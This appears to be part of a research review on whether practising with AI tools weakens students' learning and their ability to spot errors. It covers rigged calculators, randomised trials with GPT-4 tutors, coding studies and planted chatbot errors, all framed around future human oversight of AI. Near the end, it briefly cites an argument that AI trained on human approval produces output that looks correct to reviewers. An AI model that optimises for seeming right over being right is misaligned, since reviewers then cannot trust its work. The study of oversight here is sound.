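The most direct evidence on error-checking comes from three studies in which LaCour and colleagues programmed an on-screen calculator to give wrong answers. They told American undergraduates that they were helping to test a tutoring program. The students could take as long as they liked, and the calculator worked normally on the first two problems.

In the first study, 120 of the 240 students had a calculator rigged to add 15% to the answers to two of six problems. For instance, it gave 1994 − 1942 as 60 instead of 52. Half of the students saw a bare calculation, and the rest saw the same calculation as a word problem about the age of a grandmother born in 1942. The researchers counted a student as suspicious if she re-entered the calculation or ignored the display and entered the correct answer. They also invited comments at the end.

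The second study, with 120 students at another university, made the errors much larger by adding 120%, so the grandmother was now 114. It also included two new problems with false answers. The third study repeated the second with 122 students and offered a prize. The table shows the share of calculator users who became suspicious.

| Calculation | False answer | First study | Second study | Third study (prize) |
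|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 − 1942 = 52 | 60 | 21% | | |
| 1994 − 1942 = 52 | 114 | | 61% | 55% |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 = 563.83 | 648 | 7% | | |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 = 563.83 | about 1,240 | | 15% | 30% |
| −9 × −7 = 63 | −63 | | 58% | 39% |
| 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 3.45 | | 26% | 38% |

At the end of the first study, only 4 of the 120 students with a rigged calculator said they had suspected the calculator was wrong. In the later studies, about four in ten did. Among students with a working calculator, fewer than 2% retyped a calculation on the subtraction and none did on the division, so the students with rigged calculators who rechecked were responding to the false answers and not just following a habit.

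Some of the errors broke basic rules, such as a negative answer for the product of two negative numbers, or an answer above 3 for half of 0.9. The researchers expected students to be more suspicious of these answers than of ones that were merely too large, but the students were not. A four-second delay before the answer appeared, which might have given students time to estimate, also made no difference in the first study.

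In all three studies, students with better numeracy were more likely to become suspicious of the calculator. The researchers measured numeracy with 28 questions on topics such as risk, fractions and algebra. In the second study, students had about 13% higher odds of becoming suspicious for each additional question they answered correctly. More numerate students used the calculator just as often as the others, even for easy sums, but they were better at noticing when it was wrong. This supports the claim that people with weaker unaided skills are worse at detecting errors, although numerate students may differ in other ways, such as how carefully they read.

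Making the problem concrete made no clear difference when the errors were small. When they were large, it raised the odds of suspicion about eightfold in the second study. Across the studies, larger errors aroused significantly more suspicion only in concrete problems. Students may have no expectations about the result of a subtraction, but they know that hardly anyone lives to 114. Times Higher Education's *Students fail to spot simple calculator errors* reported that 47% of students showed no suspicion on learning that a woman was 114 years old, but half of the students had seen only the subtraction, with no mention of a woman.

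The researchers told students in the third study that 12 of the top 15% of performers would win a $5 gift card. These students averaged 16.6 out of 28 on the numeracy questions, compared with 14.4 in the first two studies, so they were apparently trying harder, but they were no more suspicious overall than students in the second study. However, a small chance of winning $5 is a weak incentive compared with a patient's safety, and the prize rewarded good performance in general rather than catching errors.

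The figures probably overstate how many students corrected the error, because a student who retyped the sum, saw the same wrong answer and accepted it still counted as suspicious. But they also exclude students who did the sum without the calculator. The studies had no comparison group of people who grew up without calculators, so they cannot show that calculators made students less watchful.

### How far a chatbot resembles a calculator

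Calculators are far more reliable than chatbots have been. If a student presses the right keys, the answer is correct for all practical purposes, so she mainly needs to check her typing and her choice of operation. LaCour's students had years of experience with calculators being right, and trusting the display was usually sensible. A chatbot can give a wrong answer to a clear question, and students who know this may be more suspicious of it. The percentages from the rigged calculators therefore do not transfer to AI, and experiments with deliberate chatbot errors are a better guide. Subject knowledge probably matters with AI too, since a person needs some expectation about the answer to be surprised by a wrong one.

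This difference shrinks as chatbots improve, and for routine school maths it may already be small. A more reliable chatbot would be safer for ordinary use, but its remaining errors would be no easier to find. Students who rarely see mistakes get little practice at spotting them and have less reason to look.

Calculators also do only a narrow range of tasks. A pupil who gave up written division could spend the time on estimating or interpreting results, which a basic calculator cannot do for her, and she still had to write her own history essays. A chatbot can do the division, interpret the result and write the essay. The argument that calculators free pupils for higher-level work is therefore weaker when applied to AI, unless the teacher makes sure that pupils do that work themselves.

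A calculator user must also set up the problem. A pupil who wants to leave a 15% tip on a $21 bill has to decide what to multiply by what. The second rigged-calculator study included a question, −5.25², on which the calculator worked properly. The square applies only to 5.25, so the answer is negative, but just 7 of the 120 students got it right. Most didn't know this rule, so they multiplied 5.25 by itself and gave a positive answer.

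Research on nursing students points the same way, though not consistently. *Medication dosage calculation among nursing students* reviews three studies of calculators in exams on drug doses. In one, by Shockley and colleagues, calculator use was associated with fewer arithmetic errors but more conceptual ones. Another found that calculators did not help with conceptual problems, and the third found no significant differences. A chatbot can take the whole question about the patient and the drug and return a dose. Students who work this way may never practise setting up a problem, which calculator users still had to do.

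Finally, schools kept testing arithmetic without calculators. English exam boards allowed calculators in some papers by 1978, but in the 1990s England withdrew them from some papers in its national tests. This gave pupils a reason to practise, and in the picture-copying experiment, warning participants about a test removed most of the harm from offloading. Unlike the other features, this one depends on schools rather than on the machine. A school can keep supervised tests without AI, but it cannot rely on homework marks for the same purpose.

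The reassuring result from the meta-analyses therefore applies best to schools that teach a method first, let pupils use AI alongside it and test them without it. It applies poorly to pupils who have AI do their homework, because the students in the calculator studies still had the same lessons as everyone else and had to work out for themselves which keys to press.

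## Experiments that test students after the AI is taken away

Since 2023, researchers have run experiments on what people learn when they practise with a chatbot that can do the whole exercise for them. They assign people at random to practise with or without AI, then take the AI away and give everyone the same test. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in ability and motivation, so if the AI group does worse on the test, practising with AI is the likely cause. These experiments test the first two steps of the worry together, that AI use cuts useful practice and that people with less practice do worse unaided.

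Researchers can decide who gets a chatbot, but they rarely control how people use it. Some participants ignore it, some ask for hints and others copy its answers. Each experiment's main result averages over all of them. Comparisons between those who copied and those who asked for hints are weaker evidence, because participants chose how to use the chatbot.

### Maths practice with GPT-4

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) tested nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. An earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the design in detail. In the autumn of 2023, about fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 had four 90-minute sessions, which covered around 15% of the term's maths. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic on the board, then students worked through practice problems and took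 an exam with books and laptops closed. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems, and both the practice and the exam counted towards students' grades.

Classes differed only in the practice period. Some classes had their textbooks and notes, others had an answer-giving chatbot (a general AI assistant that supplies full solutions on request), and the rest had a guided AI tutor, which gives hints and withholds the answer. Both AI tools ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 model. Teachers also wrote out, for the guided tutor, the correct solution to each problem and the mistakes students commonly make. The school already assigned students to ordinary classes at random, and the researchers left its honours classes out of the main analysis.

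| Practised with | Practice score (of 100) | Exam score without AI (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Answer-giving chatbot | 42.1 (48% higher) | 26.7 (17% lower) |
| Guided AI tutor | 64.5 (127% higher) | 31.7 (no clear difference) |

The scores for the two AI groups are the textbook group's average plus the estimated effect of the tool. The 17% loss and the loss of 5.4 points in 100 are the same result. It is about a fifth of a standard deviation, and given the statistical uncertainty, the true loss could be anywhere from about 1 to 10 points. A permanent loss of that size across a whole cohort would noticeably shrink the pool of people with rare skills, as the bell-curve example in the first section showed. But students took only one exam per topic, minutes after practice, so the result doesn't show that the loss is permanent.

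The guided tutor prevented most or all of the harm, but students who used it learned no more than those who had only a textbook, even though it more than doubled their practice scores. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have ranked the three groups in the wrong order.

GPT-4 was also weak at math by today's standards. Bastani and colleagues sent the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", to the answer-giving chatbot ten times for each of 57 practice problems, and it was right only 51% of the time. Students might therefore have done badly in the exam because they had learned wrong methods from it. To check this, the researchers compared problems the chatbot often got wrong with those it usually got right. Its errors in reasoning had no clear effect on students' results on the matching exam problems, and the researchers concluded that students did badly mainly because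 they had used the chatbot as a "crutch" instead of working through the problems.

For problems on which the chatbot never erred, the estimated exam loss was 3.5 points, but the uncertainty range includes both no loss and the full 5.4 points. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school maths, so they may do somewhat less harm than GPT-4 did, or just as much.

The same comparison suggests that many students accepted the chatbot's wrong solutions. On problems the chatbot always got right, it raised practice scores by an estimated 36 points, but on problems where its reasoning was always wrong, its users would have scored about 9 points below students with a textbook. It is not very surprising that they missed the errors, because students who are still learning a topic cannot fall back on earlier knowledge of it.

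Students also misjudged the effect on their learning. Those who used the answer-giving chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those who used the guided tutor thought they had done better in the exam when they had not. Even high-achieving students were too optimistic, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine.

### Giving up sooner

The Turkish exam could not show whether students failed to solve a problem because they didn't know how or because they gave up too soon. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) examined both possibilities in three experiments with 1,222 people in the United States, recruited through an online research platform. The AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with each problem and its solution, so participants could type "answer?" and get the answer immediately.

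In the first experiment, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. Those using AI then lost access to it without warning, and everyone had three more problems to solve. People who had used AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

That gap is too large because of how the researchers chose whom to analyse. They excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, reasoning that these people could not do basic fractions. But with AI, even someone who could not do fractions would solve at least three. Together with a simple attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, which left more weak participants among the AI users.

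Liu and colleagues fixed the problem in their second experiment by testing everyone on three easy problems before the AI appeared. The exclusion rates were then about equal, and the gap shrank to 6 points (71% against 77%). AI users still skipped slightly more problems, 10% against 7%, but a difference that small could easily be chance. The third experiment used reading comprehension questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Without the AI, AI users got 76% right and skipped 8% of questions, while the control group got 89% right and skipped 1%.

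The second fractions experiment is more trustworthy than the first. Its effect, a fifth of a standard deviation, is about the same size as the effect in Turkey, although the Turkish study tested teenagers in class and this one tested paid adults at home.

The evidence on persistence is weaker. It is clear for reading but doubtful for fractions. The participants also had little reason to persist, since their pay did not depend on their answers and there was no penalty for skipping. A code reviewer may have more reason, because they could have to answer later for giving up halfway through a difficult change. Still, oversight involves a lot of dull checking that nobody else sees, and a person who has come to expect answers within seconds might find it harder to do. Liu and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, which they did not test, that AI changes people's sense of how long a task should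 take, so unaided work feels like more effort than before.

Participants in the second experiment also reported how they had used the AI. Most (61%) had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the test problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. The few who had not used the AI at all solved 89%. These groups had done about equally well on the pretest, but it had only three easy fraction problems, so they may still have differed in how hard they were prepared to work.

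People who had asked for answers also scored 11 percentage points lower than on their own pretest, while the control group's score hardly changed. People don't forget how to subtract fractions in ten minutes, so part of the drop was probably because they tried less hard or were less warmed up, rather than because they knew less.

### Puzzles with a price on help

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, varied both whether participants could get help and how many points they lost for using it. In the study, 124 American graduates solved puzzles by putting six objects in order using five logical clues. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without help, then alone again. The "AI" was simulated by a button that revealed the correct position of one randomly chosen object. Each click deducted 0.1 points in one group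 and 0.18 in another, while each solved puzzle earned one point.

All three groups got faster with practice. Between the first and last phases, the group without AI improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, the group with expensive help by 1.66, and the group with cheap help by 1.32. One would expect this order if help displaces practice, but the difference between cheap help and none met only a lenient statistical standard (a one-sided test at the 10% level). At the end, all three groups were equally accurate, but people who had had cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had had none.

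The result is weak partly because many people did not want the help. Of the 82 participants who could click the button, 33 never did.

Wu and colleagues then measured how long people had worked alone before asking for help. Those who had worked alone for longer improved more, while the number of requests made no difference. They estimated that one extra minute of independent work during the 20-minute phase was associated with 1.5% better accuracy and 2.5% faster answers later. As with the hint-seekers, people chose how long to struggle, so the extra time may not have caused the improvement, and the interval around the estimate only just excludes zero. The result does fit the calculator experiment in which people tried to recall an answer before pressing the keys, and the generation effect in memory research.

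### Programmers learning something new

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes the experiment closest to oversight, because it tested whether people could find faults. The participants were 52 programmers, most with at least four years' experience, so the experiment examined how skilled adults learn something new. All knew the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, one of which was to write a timer that prints every passing second while other parts of the program run. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, that could write the complete solution if asked.

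Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the research. The gap, about 0.74 standard deviations, is much larger than in the maths experiments, but each group had only 26 people, so the true gap could be much smaller. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that could be due to chance.

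The gap was widest on debugging questions, which asked people to find and diagnose errors in code, and narrowest on questions about what a piece of code does. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this breakdown in advance, so the result needs to be replicated. They suggest, plausibly, that people without AI got more practice fixing errors. The median programmer without AI ran into three errors while working, compared with one for the median AI user. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, so fixing them meant learning the ideas that the quiz tested. If this is right, practice in finding faults is the first thing students lose when a tool writes clean code for them, and a student could get worse at checking while her finished work gets better.

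The quiz tested whether people could find a fault when they knew from a debugging question that there might be one. It did not test whether they would think to look for faults without that prompt, as a reviewer must when reading the fiftieth AI-written change of the week.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns.

| What they did with the AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
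|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors, again and again | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

Each row has only two to seven people, so the exact percentages mean very little. The gap between the top three rows and the bottom three is wide enough to take more seriously, and it resembles the gap between answer-seekers and hint-seekers in the fractions experiment. People who kept asking the AI to check and repair their code scored lowest. They were also the slowest, so some may have been struggling to begin with. The two people in the last row started by having the AI write the code, much as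 the full delegators did, and differed mainly in what they asked next.

In pilot studies on the first recruitment platform Shen and Tamkin tried, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter warnings. For the main study, the researchers changed platforms and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, asked their online participants not to use outside help. Secret AI use during the test would have made the harm from AI look larger if it happened in the control group and smaller if it happened in the AI group.

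### Whether faster work makes up the difference

The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, accepts that people learn less from a task when an AI does it, but argues that they may also complete more tasks. Suppose a programmer with AI learns 75% as much from each task as one without. If she completes a third more tasks, she learns as much in total as the other programmer, and if she completes twice as many, she learns 50% more.

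The quiz scores happen to give the same ratio, since 50 is about 75% of 67. But the AI users saved only about two minutes on a task that took the others more than twenty, so they could do roughly a tenth more tasks, and they would need to do a third more to break even. Goedecke points out that many of them retyped the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it, which took longer and did not raise their scores. He calculates that the rest were 25% faster, which would bring them close to breaking even. The four people who had the AI write everything were further from it. They scored 58% as much as the control group, so they needed to do 72% more tasks, but their speed allowed only about 18% more.

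A quiz score is only a rough measure of how much someone has learned. An experienced programmer can answer some of the questions from general knowledge, and subtracting those marks from both groups would lower the ratio below 75% and raise the break-even point. Goedecke complains that GPT-4o was already dated when the study came out, and coding agents now do in minutes what used to take a programmer hours. Someone who completes five times as many tasks needs to learn only a fifth as much from each to learn the same amount overall. But a programmer who barely reads what the agent has written may learn close to nothing from it, however many tasks the agent completes. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further for this reason.

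Goedecke says he does not know whether volume compensates, and he suspects that nothing replaces working slowly through code by hand. He also thinks the faster engineer would know more parts of a system in less depth. That might suit someone who decides which changes deserve a closer look more than someone who has to examine them closely.

His argument is about people at work, where there is always another task. A pupil with twenty equations for homework does not get seven more for finishing early. Unless her teacher sets more or harder work, she learns less from each problem with nothing to make up for it.

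### Brain recordings and essays

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025) drew perhaps the most public attention of these studies, but it is among the weakest. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab recorded electrical activity in the brains of 54 people as they wrote essays. According to the summary in *PAUSE* (2026), a paper on a tool for reflecting on one's AI use, participants who used ChatGPT showed the weakest connectivity across brain networks involved in memory, attention and planning. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written. Some effects persisted when they later wrote without AI. Kosmyna and colleagues called this "cognitive debt".

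*Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Stanković, Hirche and colleagues, 2026) criticises the small sample, the analysis of the brain recordings, inconsistencies in the reported results and a lack of transparency about procedures. The recordings would be hard to interpret even without those faults. A person who lets a machine write her essay does less mental work, so less of the associated brain activity is to be expected during the task and is not evidence of damage. The poor recall is more informative about learning, and it agrees with the older finding that people remember best what they have produced themselves. The lingering effects would need to be replicated in a larger group before they counted for much.

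### When the AI does the teaching

Students have also learned more from an AI tutor than from good human teaching. In a trial published in 2025, Gregory Kestin and colleagues at Harvard compared an AI tutor with a physics class. The class was a demanding comparison because it used active learning, in which students first tackle problems together and the lecturer explains afterwards. Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) reports that the two groups began with the same knowledge and that students taught by the AI averaged 4.4 on the test after the lesson, compared with 3.6 for those in class. The AI-taught students also reported more engagement and motivation.

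According to the public broadcaster KQED, the researchers told the tutor to make students think and try a problem before it revealed the answer. Students using the tutor worked on the same activities as the class, and Kestin gave the tutor the feedback notes he had prepared for his own teaching.

This result does not contradict the one from Turkey, because the two trials tested different uses of AI. In Turkey, a teacher taught every group, and the AI could only change the practice that followed. At Harvard, the AI replaced the class, and students could work through explanations at their own pace. AI could be better than a lesson for explaining momentum and still be worse than a textbook for help with homework. Harvard physics students are also unusually able and motivated, and may be less inclined than most fifteen-year-olds to avoid the work.

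There is also some evidence from ordinary schools. *GPT-4 as a Homework Tutor Can Improve Student Engagement and Learning Outcomes* (Vanzo et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial in four high-school classes that replaced traditional English homework with interactive GPT-4 sessions. Students liked the sessions and learned at least as much as they did with traditional homework, and one group learned significantly more. The AI replaced only the homework and not the lessons, so guided practice with AI need not reduce learning.

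### How much evidence there is

In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University reviewed 1,686 papers on generative AI in education and judged that 52, or about 3%, gave strong evidence of cause and effect. Of those, 42 concerned tools for students and the rest concerned tools for teachers. Most of the recent student studies took place in colleges and universities, and only five studies in the whole set tested students in American schools. The evidence on how AI affects children's learning therefore consists of a few dozen studies, many of them of adults.

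The collection comes mostly from papers posted online before journal publication, and the Stanford team used a language model for the first round of screening, so they may have missed some good studies. Even so, good studies are scarce. Of the 868 papers they added for the update, 201 used a design meant to isolate cause and effect, and 32 met their standard.

Walker and colleagues found that students generally did better when they used AI to understand material than when they used it to produce work, although neither use had a consistent effect. In one study of Canadian undergraduates, beginners who had AI generate complete programs did well on the coding task but then showed little understanding of the solution. In another, Brazilian undergraduates finished a presentation sooner with AI but did worse on a surprise test of the concepts.

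In two other studies, American college students who learned unfamiliar material with a general-purpose chatbot did better than others on a test without it, which suggests that answer-giving chatbots don't always harm learning. In one, by Contractor and Reyes, students who mainly had the AI draft their essays wrote better ones while they had it, but lost that advantage on a later essay they wrote alone. In the other, students who were already good at prompting the AI and verifying its output learned most. So the same chatbot may help students who can check its output and do little for, or even harm, those who can't. That would widen the differences in skill between future overseers, even if average skill did not fall.

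### Tests after minutes or days

Most of the experiments that found harm tested people within minutes of taking the AI away, but the effects of practice change over time. In Roediger and Karpicke's memory experiments, students who reread a passage were slightly ahead after five minutes and well behind after a week. If easy practice with a chatbot works like rereading, an immediate test will understate the harm, and an experiment that finds no difference on the day might find one later. In Turkey, students who used the guided tutor did about as well as those who used the textbook, and a second exam a month later could have checked whether that lasted.

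The harm could also fade. The textbook group would forget some of what it had learned, and all the students would revise before their final exams. Students who asked the AI for answers might recover within a day if they were only out of practice or annoyed at losing it. Liu and colleagues say they do not know whether the effects last for hours or days.

Walker and colleagues cite three studies that tested students a little later. In two, the *benefits* of learning with AI were still present three days to a week later. The third, in American schools, found no significant overall improvement on a delayed test. None of the research they reviewed establishes whether gains last beyond that.

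Even a test given a month after a single chatbot session would not show how students and teachers adapt. A student who fails an exam because she copied her homework may change her habits, and so may her teacher. A student who copies without consequences may copy more the next term, and start each new topic knowing less of the previous one. To measure these changes experimentally, researchers would have to assign students to years with or without AI. Few parents or schools would accept that, and students could easily evade it, so evidence on longer periods has to come mainly from school records.

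Nearly all of these tests also asked people to produce answers, but an overseer mostly has to judge existing ones. A student who scores 5 points lower at solving equations might be just as good at spotting a wrong solution, or much worse. Results on the debugging questions suggest she would be worse, but they come from one quiz taken by 52 adult programmers.

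## Experiments on whether students notice when AI is wrong

Checking an answer can be far easier than working it out, as when someone checks a factorisation by multiplying the factors, but it can also take the same skill, as with reading a head scan. In schoolwork, the skill needed depends on how the student checks. If she solves the problem herself and compares the results, she needs all the skill that solving it takes. If she only looks for something impossible, such as a negative length, she needs less skill but will miss any error that looks plausible. Comparing the solution with a correct one is easier still. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) notes that teachers who have a model solution can skip the work of solving the problem. An overseer seldom has a model solution, because an organisation that already had the right answers would not need the AI's.

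### Measuring error detection

Psychologists call the share of errors that a person catches her hit rate, and the share of correct answers that she wrongly rejects her false-alarm rate. Signal detection theory combines them into a measure of sensitivity, d′ ("d prime"), which describes how well she tells wrong answers from right ones:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.842 and z(5%) is −1.645. Someone who rejects right and wrong answers equally often has a d′ of 0, whether she rejects 5% or 95% of them.

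The theory assumes that every answer causes the reviewer some doubt, that wrong answers cause more doubt on average, and that she rejects an answer when her doubt passes a threshold. Her sensitivity is how much more doubt wrong answers cause than right ones, on average. Her threshold is separate from her sensitivity and depends on things like how much she trusts the source and how serious a mistake would be.

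Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of errors and wrongly rejects 5% of correct answers, which gives her a d′ of about 2.49. Some years later she catches only 50% of errors. The table shows two ways this could have happened, for a tool that gets 20 out of 1,000 scans wrong.

| Reviewer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Errors caught (of 20) | Correct readings rejected (of 980) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
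| At first | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 16 | 49 |
| After losing skill | 50% | 5% | 1.64 | 10 | 49 |
| After coming to trust the tool more | 50% | 0.65% | 2.49 | 10 | 6 |

A hospital that counted only missed errors could not tell whether a reviewer had lost skill or come to trust the tool more, and the two problems need different remedies. A reviewer who has lost skill needs practice reading scans, while one who trusts the tool more can still tell good readings from bad ones and needs a reason to act on smaller doubts, such as news of the tool's recent mistakes. Her greater trust may not be a fault, because she lets six more errors through than before but overrules 43 fewer correct readings. Whether that is worse depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

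### Planted errors in a chatbot's answers

In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) planted factual errors in a chatbot that 177 people used to study a technical subject online. The learners could check its answers against reading materials and the internet, and could earn a bonus for reporting errors. They had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens Institute of Technology, Li's university.

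The errors also badly harmed learning. Learners who met them got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right on average, while a group whose chatbot made no errors got 60% to 66% on the same problems. Undetected errors also lowered learners' confidence in their ability. Some learners suffered more than others, and Li and colleagues call for individually tailored support. They describe the setting as quasi-experimental, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 30 points or more.

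The 15% measures how often learners caught errors, not whether those who missed them knew too little to doubt the chatbot or had doubts and ignored them. The team's follow-up, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), cites earlier findings that learners miss errors because they trust the chatbot too much, have too much to take in, or put short-term gains first. In the follow-up itself, shorter replies helped learners detect logical errors, and a chatbot that always expressed uncertainty led them to adopt fewer wrong answers.

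### Learning from faulty feedback

*When LLMs Hallucinate*, presented at the same 2025 conference, reports a result that seems to contradict Li's. Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups, all of which worked on twelve maths problems. Three groups received AI-generated feedback, which was accurate for one, wrong half the time for another and always wrong for the third. The fourth received no feedback. Learners whose feedback was always wrong improved significantly more than those who received none, as did learners whose feedback was accurate, but learners whose feedback was wrong half the time did not.

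Steinbach and colleagues suggest that people learned from the faulty feedback because they noticed the errors and thought harder about the problems. The group whose feedback was always wrong did spend more time on the problems and reported more confusion than the group without feedback. Learners also rated the feedback as less accurate the more errors it contained.

Both results can hold, because the errors in the maths experiment were easier to notice. Learners soon notice feedback that is wrong every time, and because they were working on maths problems, they could compare it with their own reasoning. Li's learners were using the chatbot to find out things they did not yet know, so they had little to check a false statement against. The two teams also measured different things. A learner can improve at maths while accepting several bad explanations, so a learning gain does not show how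 many errors the learner noticed.

Learners can benefit from an unreliable AI if they know it is unreliable. *From Intuition to Understanding* (2025) reports a trial with 165 students, who were told that an AI "peer" could get up to 40% of questions wrong. Those who discussed physics misconceptions with it still scored 10.5 points higher on a later test than a control group that discussed the history of physics with it. Because the control group didn't practice the tested ideas, the trial shows only that the conversations were better than no practice. Overseers are usually in a position closer to that of Li's learners, because the systems they oversee are mostly right and the errors are scattered among good answers.

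### Following a chatbot's wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people reasoning problems with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Most participants could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o. For each problem, the researchers randomly set the chatbot to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

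In the first of three experiments, people without the chatbot solved 46% of the problems. People who had it solved 71% when it was right and about 32% when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the problems, and when they did, they rejected 20% of its wrong answers and 7% of its right ones. Those rates mean they could only weakly distinguish right answers from wrong ones (d′ of about 0.6). Having the chatbot raised people's average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

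Many of the people who accepted the chatbot's wrong answers would have chosen the same tempting answers without it, so the drop from 46% to 32% is a better measure of the harm. It is still imperfect because it averages over all the problems, including those on which people never opened the chat.

In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid one group 20 cents for each correct answer, with a chance to win $20, and told them after each problem whether their answer was right. These participants rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers and 8% of its right ones. The group without pay or feedback rejected 20% of the wrong answers and 12% of the right ones. Those rates give a d′ of about 1.2 with pay and feedback and about 0.3 without.

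Seven problems are too few to make anyone much better at reasoning, so these participants were probably using ability they already had. They also did better on a problem they had to solve without the chatbot (64% against 42%). A low d′ can therefore come from lack of effort as well as lack of skill. Lack of time also matters. In the second experiment, frequent chatbot users solved 20% of the problems on which the chatbot was wrong, but only 12% with a 30-second limit.

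That experiment combined pay with feedback, so it cannot separate their effects. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, varied feedback but not pay. Participants discussed five hard questions with a chatbot that argued for an answer the researchers had chosen. In earlier conversations, the chatbot had always been right for some participants and always wrong for others. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they sided with the always-right chatbot 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the chatbot's record made no reliable difference.

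The questions had two options each, and people in a pretest got 47% right, about what they would get by guessing. They had little knowledge to check the chatbot's answers against. A pupil new to a topic is in much the same position, and using a chatbot every day will not teach her when to distrust it unless a teacher or answer key shows her where it went wrong.

### How far subject knowledge helps

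More skilled programmers catch more faults in AI-written code, though they still miss many. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers complete six tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the automatic checks did not reveal. The researchers had told participants that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code. Beginners fixed 17% of these hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%.

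The percentages are rough because only six participants were beginners and seven were advanced, and they rated their own skill. Confidence was a poor guide to success, since programmers rated theirs at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they left a hidden fault in place. They spent nearly twice as long on tasks where they fixed the fault (10.8 minutes against 5.8), but some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

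Research on students also links detecting errors to knowledge. *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?* (2023) found that students judged ChatGPT's answers adequately when they had enough prior knowledge. When they didn't, they had trouble recognising answers that contained nothing false but missed the main point. In Steinbach's experiment, learners who knew more maths were better at identifying faulty feedback, and in the rigged-calculator studies, more numerate students were more suspicious of false results. None of these researchers experimentally varied how much people knew, so the link may arise because careful people are better at both learning a subject and checking answers.

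Students can do very well when asked directly whether an answer is right. In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) showed 38 engineering students four solutions to basic physics problems, two of them wrong. The students rejected the wrong solutions 92% of the time and the correct ones 21% of the time, which gives a d′ of about 2.2. Deutsch and Oca conclude that students do not reliably detect errors, but in their data the students rejected correct solutions more often than they accepted wrong ones.

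The difference from the 15% in Li's study is probably due largely to the task. The engineering students had taken or were taking courses in the subject, and they had to judge every solution. Li's learners were trying to learn something new and had to think of checking without being prompted. Real oversight includes both situations. A radiologist must judge each scan, while a manager who reads an AI's summary may never think to check its accuracy.

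Experts miss errors too, especially small ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that rates teaching videos, experts detected 29% of planted errors that were two points off, 41% at three points and 55% at four. Knowing how people go wrong may also be less useful for checking AI. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI errors may not resemble human ones, and that training on human approval favours output that looks correct to reviewers. A teacher who knows the mistakes fourteen-year-olds usually make could be slower to spot an unfamiliar one made by AI.

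### Whether earlier AI use makes people worse at checking

These experiments show that novices often miss AI errors, but not that AI made them worse at catching errors, because beginners have always struggled to spot mistakes in subjects they barely know. To test whether AI use weakens this skill, researchers would have to give similar people different amounts of AI use and then compare how well they check the same material. Few have tried, and the debugging quiz for programmers is one of the closest attempts.

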